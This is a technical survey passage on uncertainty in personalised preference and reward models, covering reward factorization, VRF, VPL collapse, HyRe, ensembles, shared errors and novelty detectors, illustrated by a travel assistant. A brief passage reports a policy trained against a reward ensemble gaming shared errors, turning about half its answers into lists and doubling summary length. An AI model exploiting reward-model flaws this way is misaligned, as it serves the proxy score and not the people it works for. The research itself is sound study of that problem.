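Suppose the average traveller gives overnight travel a weight of −1, and so picks a night train over an otherwise equal day train 27% of the time. The assistant's traveller has made six such choices and taken the night train four times. Precision, the inverse of variance, adds up across independent sources of evidence, which here are the population and the six choices. By the Laplace formula, a choice with a probability near 50% adds about 0.25 to the precision of the weight, so the six choices add about 1.5.

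| | Population variance 1 | Population variance 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Precision from other people | 1 | 10 |
| Precision from the six choices | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Share supplied by other people | 40% | 87% |
| Standard deviation of the weight | 0.63 | 0.29 |
| Predicted chance of a night train | 50% | 31% |
| Chance one standard deviation either side | 35% to 65% | 25% to 38% |

The estimate in the last column looks more certain, even though we have no more data about the traveller. It also assigns a 31% probability to something the traveller did four times out of six.

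That could still be the better prediction. If the variance is 0.1, only about one traveller in 1,300 likes night trains as much as day trains, and four bookings out of six are more likely to be luck. But this depends on the traveller belonging to the population from which the builders estimated the variance. If they used business travellers and the assistant works for a student, the standard deviation of 0.29 is a poor measure of the uncertainty about the student's preferences.

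A builder can calculate the 87% by dividing the posterior variance (0.087) by the population variance (0.1), but not from the posterior alone. The home assistant that An, Xuan and colleagues imagined would need a number like this to distinguish its user's habits from other people's.

### Sharing the reward functions themselves

In the travel example, the builders chose the features: price, time and overnight travel. For options such as chatbot answers, there is no obvious list. Reward factorization learns one from everybody's choices and gives each user u a short set of weights:

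r_u = w_u · φ

Here φ is a list of K shared reward functions, called bases, and w_u contains K nonnegative weights that add up to one. For travellers, one basis might reward low prices, another short trips and a third comfort. Because the weights add up to one, modelling a new person requires estimating only K − 1 numbers.

*PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) similarly builds its model of each person from a few shared prototypes. The test used pairs of summaries, where most users preferred the longer one and the rest preferred the shorter one. An earlier personalised method chose correctly 91% of the time for people in its training data but only 55% of the time for new people. PAL reached 92% for new people after ten choices from each. However, the data contained only two kinds of people, and ten choices are plenty to tell which kind someone is.

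How well the shared part works depends on how many people contributed to it. *Capturing Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) derives an error bound for reward models that adapt to a user. The bound depends on both the number of people who gave feedback and the number of examples, so more choices from the same few people don't fully make up for having so few people.

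### Variational Reward Factorization

Ordinary reward factorization estimates one set of weights per person without measuring how well that person's choices support it. Variational Reward Factorization (VRF), by Lee, Kweon and colleagues, instead represents each person as a Gaussian distribution in a shared space of tastes.

It starts by encoding each past choice separately. A language model turns the chosen and rejected answers into vectors. A small neural network takes the average of the two vectors and the difference between them, and outputs a Gaussian with mean mᵢ and standard deviation sᵢ in each of 64 dimensions. VRF then multiplies these Gaussians together, which gives the person's own Gaussian:

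1/s_u² = Σ 1/sᵢ²

m_u = s_u² × Σ mᵢ/sᵢ²

Choices with a small sᵢ therefore count for more. Each basis also has a Gaussian in this space, with mean m_k and standard deviation s_k. VRF measures how far the person is from each basis by the squared Wasserstein distance, which for these Gaussians is

(‖m_u − m_k‖² + ‖s_u − s_k‖²) / 64

and converts the distances into weights that add up to one, with nearer bases getting more.

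To predict a choice between two options, VRF computes the reward gap under each basis. It takes the weighted mean m_Δ and the weighted variance s_Δ² of these gaps, and predicts

P = σ( m_Δ / √(1 + π s_Δ²/8) )

The square root pulls the prediction towards 50% when the bases differ on the pair. Training maximises the logarithm of this probability for the choices people made, and pairs with a very large s_Δ hardly change the model. Lee, Kweon and colleagues call this a variance-attenuated loss. Of two further terms, one keeps the bases apart from one another, and the other makes the population act as a prior by keeping each person's Gaussian near the bases.

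VRF was tested on people in the training data and on new people, for whom it had only a few past choices. The table compares its accuracy with that of a single Bradley–Terry model fitted to everyone.

| Dataset | People | Single model, known / new people | VRF, known / new people |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, most varied tastes | 2,000 simulated | 90.3% / 90.5% | 95.6% / 95.1% |
| TL;DR, 150 training choices per known person | 40 real | 61.5% / 60.4% | 63.3% / 62.4% |
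| PRISM | 1,246 real | 60.0% / 60.2% | 62.1% / 61.6% |

The gain was about five points for simulated people and between 1.4 and 2.1 points for real ones. The simulated people suit the method because each one's preferences are a weighted sum of ten reward models' scores, which is the form reward factorization assumes. On the same data, a method that fits fixed weights to each person got 94.4% for known people but 81.1% for new ones.

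Accuracy was the main metric, but Lee, Kweon and colleagues also compared VRF's calibration with the single model's. On PRISM, VRF's ECE was 0.027, compared with 0.084 for the single model. On TL;DR, VRF's ECE was lower with 100 training choices per known person (0.076 compared with 0.135), but slightly higher with 150 (0.122 compared with 0.116).

These averages don't show whether VRF makes more mistakes about people with a large s_u, and an agent would need to know this before relying on s_u. Lee, Kweon and colleagues sorted new PRISM users into three groups by s_u, and VRF was the most accurate method in each group. But this compares methods within each group, so VRF could rank first in all three even if s_u were unrelated to its error.

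### Conflicting choices shrink the variance too

Every 1/sᵢ² in the formula for s_u is positive, so each added choice makes s_u smaller, whatever the choice was. For example, suppose two choices each have sᵢ = 1 in some dimension. If both have a mean of +1, the person's mean is 1 and the variance is 0.5. If one has a mean of +1 and the other −1, the person's mean is 0, but the variance is still 0.5.

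The encoder cannot correct for this, because it processes each choice separately. Lee, Kweon and colleagues nevertheless present s_u as a measure of how varied a person's preferences are. They show two users with ten choices each. The user whose choices were spread over five bases had a larger s_u than the user whose choices fell under two. The product formula does not take that spread into account, so the encoder must have given the more varied user's choices larger values of sᵢ, which it might also do for choices that all agree.

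Shrinking variance is sometimes correct even when choices conflict. Under the Bradley–Terry model, someone with a mild preference will choose inconsistently, and each choice still helps to estimate how mild the preference is. But the variance also shrinks when choices conflict for a reason outside the model, such as an employer paying for half of the trips. The Laplace formula has the same defect.

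Repeating a choice has a similar effect. Forty copies of one choice divide its variance by forty in all 64 dimensions, including any that are unrelated to the choice, unless the encoder has learned to output a very large sᵢ for those dimensions.

### A well-known person and an uncertain action

Lee, Kweon and colleagues note that s_u describes uncertainty about the person, while s_Δ describes uncertainty about a particular pair of options. Suppose a traveller puts a weight of 0.5 on each of two bases, budget and comfort. One action beats its alternative by 2 on both bases. Another beats its alternative by 5 on budget but is worse by 1 on comfort. The average gap is 2 in both cases, and s_u is the same because the person is the same. But s_Δ is 0 for the first action and 3 for the second, so VRF predicts that the traveller has an 88% chance of picking the first over its alternative and a 72%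 chance of picking the second over its alternative.

An agent that checked only s_u would treat these two actions alike. But VRF calculates s_Δ from a single set of weights, so s_Δ does not measure missing evidence either. Equal weights could describe a traveller who always balances budget against comfort, in which case the gap for the second candidate is exactly 2 and the chance is 88%. They could also describe a traveller who cares about only one of the two, when the record does not show which. The chance is then the average of 99% and 27%, or 63%. VRF gives 72% in both cases, and would still do so after a thousand choices if the weights stayed equal.

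The reverse can also happen. If one early choice puts all the weight on a single basis, s_Δ is zero for every pair of options. And if all the bases were learned only from day trips, their predictions for a night train may happen to agree, making s_Δ small even though none of the data covers that action.

### When the model ignores the person

Variational preference learning (VPL), which Sriyash Poddar and colleagues introduced in 2024, also encodes a person's choices as a Gaussian. It draws a hidden variable z from that Gaussian and feeds it directly into the reward network as an extra input, without using shared bases. Training favours accurate predictions and penalises each person's Gaussian for differing from one with mean 0 and variance 1.

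With few choices per person, the penalty can exceed the gain in log-likelihood. For a one-dimensional z, a Gaussian with mean 1 and variance 0.4 incurs a penalty of 0.66 at full strength. If using it raises the predicted probability of each of the person's choices from 50% to 55%, the log-likelihood rises by 0.095 per choice, or 0.57 for six choices and 5.7 for sixty. The gain exceeds the penalty with sixty choices but not with six, so with six the training objective is better if this person is given the standard Gaussian, which incurs no penalty. If that holds for most people, the reward network learns to ignore z. This is called posterior collapse, and Lee, Kweon and colleagues, citing work by Gihoon Kim and Euntai Kim, say that sparse feedback causes it in VPL.

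Collapse makes the usual test of epistemic uncertainty misleading. The Gaussian over z is as wide as it can sensibly be, which suggests high uncertainty about the person. But when the network's output doesn't depend on z, every sampled z produces the same reward. An agent that measured uncertainty by the spread of sampled rewards would find almost none, for any person and any action. Builders can check for collapse by giving the model somebody else's choices. If its predictions hardly change, it has collapsed.

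In the VRF experiments, VPL was less accurate on all three datasets than a single model shared by all users. For new PRISM users, VPL scored 58.8% and the shared model 60.2%. This is consistent with collapse but doesn't prove it, since a poor encoder could have the same effect. VRF's prior seems to matter, because accuracy on the simulated users fell from 95.3% to 91.7% when Lee, Kweon and colleagues replaced the mixture of bases with one standard Gaussian.

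### Reweighting ready-made interpretations

Another way to borrow is to prepare many reward functions in advance and let a new person's choices select among them. Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*, call their version HyRe. They attach 100 small output layers, or heads, to one language model and train them all on the same large set of comparisons. Each head includes a fixed random component, so the heads fit the training data but differ elsewhere. A new user then labels a few pairs, and each head gets a weight proportional to

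exp(−number of mistakes on those pairs)

If three heads make zero, one and three mistakes on five pairs, their weights are 71%, 26% and 4%. This weighting resembles Bayes' rule, but uses a count of mistakes in place of the likelihood. The count limits the effect of one odd answer, whereas a likelihood can almost eliminate a head that was confidently wrong once. On one dataset with ten labelled pairs, counting mistakes gave 71% accuracy and the likelihood gave 62%.

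On RewardBench, the original two-billion-parameter reward model scored 88.4%, and the 100 heads with equal weights scored 87.1%. Fitting the weights to one labelled pair from each of the benchmark's datasets lowered the score to 86.5%, but using five pairs from each raised it to 88.5%, and ten raised it to 89.7%. The "users" in these tests were whole datasets, each representing one kind of preference, such as refusing dangerous requests. A real person's first five choices may be less consistent.

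HyRe can also give one head most of the weight when no head fits well. The weights depend only on the differences between the heads' mistake counts, so heads with two, three and five mistakes on five pairs get the same 71%, 26% and 4% as before. Lee, Williams and colleagues acknowledge that reweighting cannot recover preferences outside the range the heads span. On four datasets with other kinds of distribution shift, it did no better than equal weights. An agent could record the best head's mistake count alongside the weights, although five pairs give only a rough idea of how well a head fits.

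### The person unlike anyone else

Now suppose that the assistant's traveller loves night trains, with a weight of +3, but comes from the population with mean −1 and variance 0.1. They would take a night train over an equal day train 95% of the time. After six night bookings in a row, the model predicts a 35% chance of a seventh, with a range from 29% to 42% at one standard deviation. The prediction reaches 50% only after 20 night bookings in a row, whereas two would be enough if the population variance were 1. Few households in Rossi and Allenby's purchase records have made as many as 20 choices of any kind.

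The thin tails of the normal distribution cause this. Rossi and Allenby warn that a normal prior pulls estimates for unusual people strongly towards the average, and can hide two distinct groups within a population. They favour a mixture of normal distributions, some of which can be very wide. Suppose the builders assume that 5% of travellers come from a group with the same mean but a variance of 10. After six night bookings in a row, the probability that this traveller belongs to the wide group is about 91%, and the predicted chance of a seventh night booking is 88%.

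Models that build each person as a weighted average of shared parts cannot represent a preference outside the range of those parts. If three bases rate a night train lower than a day train by 1, 2 and 3, every weighted average of them rates it lower by between 1 and 3. The predicted chance of choosing the night train can then never exceed 27%, however many night trains the traveller books. Rossi and Allenby describe critics making the same objection to older marketing models that sorted customers into a few segments, and it applies to both PAL's prototypes and VRF's bases.

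A traveller who has never had the chance to book a night train is even harder to protect. In the population with variance 0.1, the model starts with a standard deviation of 0.32 for the overnight weight, which reflects only how much other people differ. For the night-train lover, the estimate is off by more than twelve of those standard deviations, and no choice in the record contradicts it. If a mixture's wide group covers all of a person's weights at once, unusual choices about day trips can also increase the uncertainty about night travel. This doesn't help when the traveller's tastes in day trips are ordinary.

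## Ensembles and what their disagreement measures

The model was confident about the night-train lover because nothing in that person's own record contradicted the evidence from other people. An ensemble is another way to look for missing evidence. Builders train several preference models, called members, on the same choices and compare their scores for a candidate action. If members that all fit the record disagree about an overnight train, the record does not settle the question. Agreement is harder to interpret because the members may all be wrong in the same way.

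### Making the members differ

Two models with the same architecture, data, starting weights and training order will end up identical, so builders have to vary something. In a deep ensemble, as *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) defines it, every member has the same architecture and training data but a different random seed, which determines its starting weights and the order in which it processes the data. *Deep Ensembles* (2019) investigated why varying the seed is enough. It found that networks from different random starts made very different predictions, while networks from a single training run made similar ones even when their weights were far apart.

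Builders can also vary the data each member trains on. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, gave each comparison a weight of either 2 or 0, at random, for each member, so each member learned from about half of the comparisons. This is a serious drawback when a personal record is short, since each member would learn from only about twenty of a traveller's forty bookings.

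Training a full copy of a language model for each ensemble member takes a lot of computing power and storage. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten reward models of two billion parameters each, which together took up about 90 gigabytes. The models scored the same answers differently even though all ten had learned from the same data. Ensembles need less computing power and storage when their members share most of one language model. Builders can attach several heads to the shared model, as HyRe does, or train several adapters, which are small sets of extra weights spread through the network. They can also use dropout, which randomly switches off some of the network's internal units, so that one trained network gives a slightly different reward each time it scores an option.

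### Averages, spreads and centring

Suppose there are K members and member k gives an option the reward r_k. The usual summary is the mean and standard deviation:

m = (1/K) Σ r_k

s = √( Σ (r_k − m)² / (K − 1) )

For example, five linear members might all assign a seven-hour afternoon train for €90 a reward 1.0 lower than that of a three-hour flight for €140, so each predicts a 27% chance that the traveller takes the train. If their weights for overnight travel are 0.8, −1.2, 0.3, −0.4 and 0.5, the reward gaps for the same train overnight are −0.2, −2.2, −0.7, −1.4 and −0.5. The mean gap is still −1.0, but the standard deviation is 0.80, and the members' predictions range from 10% to 45%.

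The spread of the members' predictions helps separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. *JUCAL* (2026) contrasts an ensemble whose members all give every outcome about the same probability with one whose members give high probabilities to different outcomes. If half of the members give the train a 95% chance of being chosen and the other half give it 5%, the total variance is 0.25, of which 0.20 is epistemic.

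A spread of rewards can also be meaningless, because each member's rewards may be shifted by a different constant. One member might score a train at −4.1 and a flight at −4.3, while another scores them at 5.9 and 5.7. Both make the same prediction, but the standard deviation of the train's reward is 7.1.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that the constant can differ for every prompt given to a language model, which makes the median or minimum across members meaningless as well. They add a small penalty to the training objective:

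η × (r(A) + r(B))²

The penalty pulls the two rewards in each training pair towards opposite values, which in this example would be 0.1 and −0.1 for both members. *RewardUQ* uses the same penalty and notes that practitioners often overlook it.

The penalty applies only to training pairs, so members could still have different constants for an unfamiliar kind of situation. An agent comparing a candidate action with an alternative can avoid this problem by having each member compute the gap between the two, which cancels that member's constant, and then taking the mean and standard deviation of the gaps.

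### Why members agree on familiar choices

Training teaches every ensemble member to predict the recorded choices, so the members tend to agree wherever those choices determine the answer. Elsewhere, their scores depend on what the builders varied between members. The 2023 tutorial *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* explains that random initial weights and data orders lead networks to different solutions, whose predictions differ mainly outside the training data.

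Linear rewards show how much an ensemble's disagreement depends on what the builders varied. In the earlier example of forty bookings, twenty differed only in price and twenty only in time, and there were no night trains. The table gives the standard deviation, across a large ensemble, of the reward gap between each of the two trains and the €140 flight. The random starting values for each weight have a standard deviation of 1, and the builders train every member until it stops improving.

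| How the members differ | Afternoon train | Overnight train |
|---|---|---|
| Random starts | 0 | 1.0 |
| Random starts, with a small penalty on large weights | 0 | 0 |
| Resampled choices, with all weights starting at zero | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Random starts and resampled choices | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Laplace posterior, for comparison | 0.91 | 1.35 |

(The resampled rows use the same approximation as the Laplace example, in which every choice has a slope of 0.25.)

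If the ensemble's members differ only in their random starting weights, they all end up with the same price and time weights, because the bookings determine the best fit. They therefore agree about the afternoon train, even though forty choices leave plenty of uncertainty about it. No booking changes the overnight weight, so it stays at its random starting value in each member, and the members disagree. A penalty on large weights, which is common in training, pulls that weight to zero in every member and removes the disagreement.

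Resampling shows how uncertain the price and time weights are, but not how uncertain the overnight weight is, because the traveller's record contains no night trains and so no resample does either. If the traveller had taken even one night train, only about half of the members would train on that booking, so their estimates of the overnight weight would differ.

The combined ensemble comes close to the posterior only because the random starts have the same standard deviation as the prior. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves a general version of this for linear regression with more weights than data points. If the starting weights have standard deviation α, the ensemble's variance for a new input x is

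α² ‖Px‖²

where Px is the part of x that lies outside every direction in the training data. Under a Gaussian prior with standard deviation τ, the correct variance is τ²‖Px‖². The ensemble is therefore wrong by a factor of (α/τ)², and α is a training setting that has nothing to do with the person. Ensembles of 256 members matched the formula with a median error of 1.9%.

Others defend ensembles as an approximation to Bayesian inference. According to *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024), random starts let the members find different solutions that fit the data, and the penalty on large weights acts as an implicit prior. Young accepts that members can be true posterior samples if builders draw the starting weights from the prior and anchor training to them, but notes that builders usually do neither. *RewardUQ* moves toward this with a penalty that keeps each head close to its own random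 start. In the linear example, that penalty would preserve the disagreement about night trains, but the builders' choices would still determine how large the disagreement is.

### A weak signal in fine-tuned language models

Gleave and Irving ran an early test of ensembles for language reward models. They started each member from the same pretrained language model, replaced its last layer with a randomly initialized one, and fine-tuned the whole network on people's choices between two summaries of a Reddit post. They then tested whether disagreement between members was useful for active learning, in which a model selects the comparisons for people to label next. If members disagree because evidence is missing, labelling the comparisons with the most disagreement should improve the model faster than labelling random ones.

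With 4,096 labels, selecting comparisons by the variance between ensemble members was no better than selecting them at random, and neither was letting a randomly chosen member select them. In an earlier study on simulated robots and Atari games, Paul Christiano and colleagues found that a similar method helped in about three-quarters of tasks.

To find out why, Gleave and Irving replaced the human labels with labels drawn from another reward model, so that they knew the true probability of every choice. They then compared the ensemble's disagreement on each pair of summaries with its actual error. The rank correlation was about 0.25 with three members and reached its highest value, 0.36, with 42. If disagreement and error were jointly normal, a correlation of 0.36 would mean that, of two random pairs of summaries, the one with more disagreement also had the larger error 62% of the time, compared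 with 50% for guessing. The ensemble's average predictions were nevertheless well calibrated, so checking their calibration would not have revealed this weak correlation.

They suspected that the members were too similar because they all started from one pretrained model. Only the last layer was randomly initialised, and resampling the data made no significant difference. They also noted that random selection might be hard to beat on a task as narrow as summarisation.

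Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, are more positive. They fine-tune three ensemble members, each from an existing reward model, and measure uncertainty as the largest difference between any two members' rewards. They report that predictions with low uncertainty are far more reliable, and that filtering out the uncertain ones improves the training of language models. This is compatible with the less positive results, because even a weak correlation between disagreement and error makes the low-disagreement half of a dataset more accurate on average. That helps someone filtering thousands of examples more than an agent deciding about one action.

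### RewardUQ's comparison of four methods

*RewardUQ*, from February 2026, compares four ways of attaching uncertainty to a reward model:

- twenty small heads on one fixed language model
- eight adapters, each with its own output layer
- dropout with twenty random masks, on a model whose reward is how much more probable fine-tuning made an answer
- a Bayesian linear head, which uses the Laplace formula on a language model's internal features

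Each method assigns each answer a reward r and an uncertainty u, which form an interval r ± βu. A prediction counts as confident if the two answers' intervals do not overlap. The confident-true rate is the share of all comparisons where the model is confident and right, and the confident-false rate is the share where it is confident and wrong.

For example, suppose a model predicts 1,000 comparisons. It gets 800 right, 500 of them confidently, and 200 wrong, 40 of them confidently. Its confident-true rate is 50% and its confident-false rate is 4%. Overall, 20% of its predictions are wrong, compared with about 7% of its confident ones.

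To rank models, *RewardUQ* combines these rates with the overall accuracy a:

score = CT / (a + 0.2(1 − a)) − CF / ((1 − a) + 0.2a)

where CT and CF are the confident-true and confident-false rates. The example model scores 0.48. A model with the same accuracy that was confident about everything would score 0.40, so the ranking rewards uncertainty that falls mainly on wrong predictions.

The test for confidence is stricter than an agent needs, because it compares separate intervals without accounting for the uncertainty that two options share. Suppose the five linear members from earlier compare the seven-hour overnight trains for €100 and €150. With β = 2, the value used for the heads, the intervals are −7.1 to −3.9 for the €100 train and −8.1 to −4.9 for the €150 train. They overlap, so the prediction counts as unconfident, even though every member rates the cheaper train exactly 1.0 higher.

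The researchers tuned the methods on UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 62,000 comparisons, and also trained them on two larger datasets, of about 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons. They tested every model on RewardBench. The Bayesian linear head scored highest in most settings, but the ensemble of heads did better when trained on UltraFeedback.

The starting model's size and prior training had the most effect. Methods that leave the language model fixed did much better when it had already been fine-tuned as a reward model on about 26 million comparisons. With a general-purpose starting model, they did worse than adapters and dropout, which can adjust the model's internal features. Larger models brought diminishing gains in the ranking score, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence. The paper concludes that most earlier work would have benefited from a better starting model.

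This comparison is useful for building a general reward model, but less so for building a personal assistant. All the models learn one reward function for a whole population, and the benchmark, RewardBench, does not vary how far its test pairs lie from the training data. A high score therefore does not show whether disagreement would rise when a traveller who has only taken day trains considers a night train.

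### Errors that every member shares

Disagreement cannot detect an error that every member of an ensemble shares. Suppose the builders train each member on a different resample of choices by the traveller whose cheaper trips all left at dawn, but leave out departure times. Every member would learn that the traveller prefers to pay more, so all would wrongly predict that the traveller will reject a cheaper train at noon.

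This is a shared error. It may come from a missing feature, as here, or from a common starting model, an assumption built into every member, or a bias in how the choices were recorded. Adding members does not help, because each new one makes the same error.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that the scores inside an ensemble cannot reveal such an error. Apart from constants, member j's score for an action a is the action's true value plus that member's error:

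r_j(a) = q(a) + e_j(a)

Now choose any function h(a) that averages zero over the possible actions. Add it to the true value and subtract it from every member's error:

r_j(a) = (q(a) + h(a)) + (e_j(a) − h(a))

The scores have not changed, so their mean, their spread and anything else computed from them are also the same. But the true values are different, and so is the error that all members share. In the traveller's case, the members would give the same scores whether they are right and this person prefers to pay more, or the person dislikes dawn departures and every member is wrong about noon trains.

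To tell these cases apart, builders need evidence from outside the ensemble or an extra assumption about the errors. If the traveller accepts one cheap noon train, that is weak evidence that the members are wrong, and accepting several would be strong evidence. However, Afrin and Shihab show that noise in the outside evidence looks exactly like shared error. If builders compare every member with one imperfect judge, the judge's mistakes appear as an error common to all members.

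Their solution is to calculate the members' errors against each of two outside measures whose own errors are unrelated, then take the covariance between the two sets of results. The noise cancels on average in this covariance. Finding two suitable measures is hard. When they used two reward models from different families as judges, the models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended questions.

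### How many members an ensemble is worth

Shared error also limits how much builders gain by averaging. Suppose each of J members has an error with variance σ², and the average correlation between two members' errors is ρ. The variance of the average error is then

σ² × (1 + (J − 1)ρ) / J

This equals the variance for a smaller number of independent members, the effective size:

J_eff = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

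At ρ = 0.6, five members count as 1.47 independent ones and a hundred count as 1.66. Adding more members can never raise this count above 1/ρ, which is 1.67. The table sets σ = 1 and compares the actual error of the average with the error builders would infer from the members' disagreement if they assumed independence.

| Members | Effective size | Actual standard deviation of the average's error | Standard deviation assuming independence |
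|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.47 | 0.82 | 0.28 |
| 20 | 1.61 | 0.79 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 1.66 | 0.78 | 0.06 |

Using the spread between members directly as the uncertainty, as *RewardUQ* does, avoids the worst of this. With ρ = 0.6, that spread is 0.63 at any ensemble size, which is still below the actual error. A stronger shared error makes the ensemble look more certain while making it less accurate. At ρ = 0.9, the spread falls to 0.32, while the actual error of five members rises to 0.96.

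The correlations measured between models' errors are high enough to reduce an ensemble's effective size substantially. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine language models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate to each other, and compared their answers with the majority answer of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors on the main dataset was 0.39, which makes the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. All nine gave the same answer to 319 of the 1,000 items, and 9% of those answers were wrong. On pairwise preferences from RewardBench, the nine were equivalent to 2.0 votes. Afrin and Shihab obtained an effective size of about 1.5 for four reward models.

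A builder cannot calculate ρ from the ensemble alone, because ρ is a correlation between errors, and measuring errors requires knowing the true answer. The builder can estimate ρ for familiar trips from held-out choices. The correlation might be much higher for night trains, but the builder cannot check this if the record contains none.

### Separate pretraining

Eisenstein and colleagues tested Gleave and Irving's suspicion that ensemble members are too similar when they share a pretrained model. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five language models with different random seeds and fine-tuned each one five times on human preferences. The 25 reward models of each size were almost equally accurate on held-out data like the training data. For the largest size, accuracy on summaries was 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

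The reward models differed much more when choosing among new outputs. Two models from different pretraining runs disagreed on the best of 16 summaries more than half the time. Models from the same pretraining run also gave each other's top choices higher scores than models from other runs did. Models that differed only in their fine-tuning seed therefore shared errors, which became visible when they were compared with separately pretrained models.

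Pretraining the ensemble members separately also improved results. Each kind of model picked the best of several summaries, and a larger reward model compared the picks with ordinary outputs. The picks won 85.3% of the time for a single reward model, 87.3% for an ensemble whose members shared pretraining, and 90% for an ensemble whose members were pretrained separately. The larger model was trained on the same preference data, so it may have shared some of the smaller models' errors.

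Even ensemble members that were pretrained separately shared errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a chatbot to score highly with one such ensemble, the proportion of its answers written as lists rose from about 8% in the preference data to about 50%. The same happened when they used any one of three of the five members alone. With another ensemble, summaries roughly doubled in length. People had slightly preferred longer summaries in the training data, and every member extended that preference to lengths well beyond those people had judged.

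Eisenstein and colleagues cite earlier findings that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between preferred and rejected options, but underestimate it far from the training data. Members can extrapolate from the same pattern in the same way. For example, if a traveller had mostly chosen the shorter trip, every member of a travel assistant's ensemble might give a very high reward to a 40-minute connection between two flights, because the training data included no connections short enough to miss.

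For a personal assistant, separate pretraining is expensive and would not correct errors in the person's own record. An ensemble of five independently pretrained models would still infer the wrong preference from the dawn departures. Kohli's results also suggest that separate pretraining has limits, since models from seven different families made many of the same mistakes.

### When more training removes the disagreement

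Members can also agree without being mistaken when they lack evidence about the individual. Young gives an example that applies to a model trained on many people's records. Suppose half of all travellers take night trains 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, and their day bookings do not reveal which half they belong to. For a traveller with only day bookings, the best single prediction is 50%. Every well-trained member will therefore predict 50%, and their disagreement will be close to zero.

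Most of the uncertainty is nevertheless epistemic, because a few night bookings would show which half the traveller belongs to. A set of posterior samples would reveal this uncertainty, since half would predict 90% and the other half 10%. Young trained ensembles of eight small networks on a problem with this structure. The correct epistemic uncertainty, measured as mutual information, was 0.368 throughout. The ensemble estimate was 0.231 early in training and 0.00035 at the end.

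The 50% prediction would also pass any calibration test on travellers of this kind, since half of their choices would be night trains. An agent would take the members' agreement on 50% to mean that the traveller has no settled preference. This result applies when members learn to predict many people's choices and take one person's record as input. Members trained only on the traveller's own bookings would not have learned about the two groups, and their disagreement would reflect their random initialization.

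### Newer tests outside preference learning

Several 2026 studies tested ensemble disagreement against the errors of models that predict something other than preferences. Those errors are easier to measure, but the results cannot show how well the method works for a traveller's preferences.

*Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) examined an ensemble that predicts the movements of a four-legged robot. Over 100-step forecasts, disagreement and error had a rank correlation of 0.90, far higher than in Gleave and Irving's test. But only 4.6% of the errors were within one standard deviation, compared with 68% for a correct Gaussian estimate. This was partly because the released software fed the ensemble's average back to every member at each step, which kept the members' predictions from diverging. Letting each member continue from its own predictions raised the figure to 33%. Even in single-step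 forecasts, which involve no feedback, errors were larger than the spread implied.

An agent could still use a spread like this to decide which of two actions to check first, but the builders would have to rescale it against known outcomes before the agent could use it to decide whether the traveller is at least 90% likely to accept an action. Singh found that rescaling corrected the proportion of errors within one standard deviation but not within two, and that the evidence was mixed for recordings the model had never seen. The study covers one robot, one way of walking and one dataset.

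The five members of the robot's ensemble were heads on a shared network, and Singh notes that such members can disagree only about information that the shared network passes on. The same limit applies to *RewardUQ*'s ensemble of heads. If the language model's features barely distinguish a night train from a day train, twenty heads will receive almost the same input for both and will disagree about equally on both.

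Fully separate networks do not always solve this. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found that independently initialized networks for graph data learned nearly the same function, despite having different weights. They continued to agree when the inputs shifted and the networks' errors grew.

*The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) reports the test closest to the night-train problem. It used models that predict the consequences of actions in a simulated environment, and varied how far the cases were from the training data. Disagreement among five models had a rank correlation of 0.68 with their error for situations and actions typical of the task, but 0.03 for random actions. The correlation weakened as either the starting situation or the actions became less familiar. Disagreement ranked the errors better when combined, at equal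 weight, with a separate score for how well the training data supported each case.

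## Detectors for actions unlike past choices

The support score in that last experiment is a simple out-of-distribution detector. Such a detector measures how much an input differs from the training data and flags it if the difference exceeds a threshold. A travel assistant could check every booking this way and ask the traveller before making one that differs too much from their past bookings.

Unfamiliar bookings and wrongly predicted bookings overlap only partly. Suppose again that the cheaper trip in every past choice left at dawn, and that the traveller dislikes dawn departures. The preference model does not include departure times, airlines or refunds. The traveller often changes plans but does not care which airline runs a flight.

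| | Model predicts the choice well | Model predicts the choice badly |
|---|---|---|
| Unlike past choices | A flight with a new airline | A non-refundable fare |
| Looks like past choices | Another cheap dawn trip | A cheap noon trip |

The assistant needs to separate the left column from the right, whereas a perfect novelty detector would separate the top row from the bottom. In *TrustLoRA*, Zhu and Zhang (2025) describe the assistant's kind of goal for image classifiers. A reliable classifier should accept the inputs it gets right, and reject both altered inputs that it gets wrong and inputs of an entirely new kind. Researchers have mostly tested these abilities separately, according to *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026), which argues for testing them together. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites several studies in which methods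 designed to find unfamiliar inputs were generally weak at finding wrong predictions.

### Distance from past choices

A nearest-neighbour detector scores an option x by its distance from the kth closest past option:

s(x) = ‖x − x₍ₖ₎‖

With k = 1, a single unusual booking is enough to stop the detector from flagging similar options. If the traveller once took a night train to a funeral, every similar night train will lie close to a past option, although one booking reveals little about the traveller's taste. With k = 5, the score stays high until the record contains five such bookings. *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) found that extreme training examples weaken distance-based detectors for images, and that moving them towards the centre of the data improves detection.

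The Mahalanobis distance takes account of how features vary together. With μ as the average of the past options and Σ as their covariance matrix, it is

D(x) = √( (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) )

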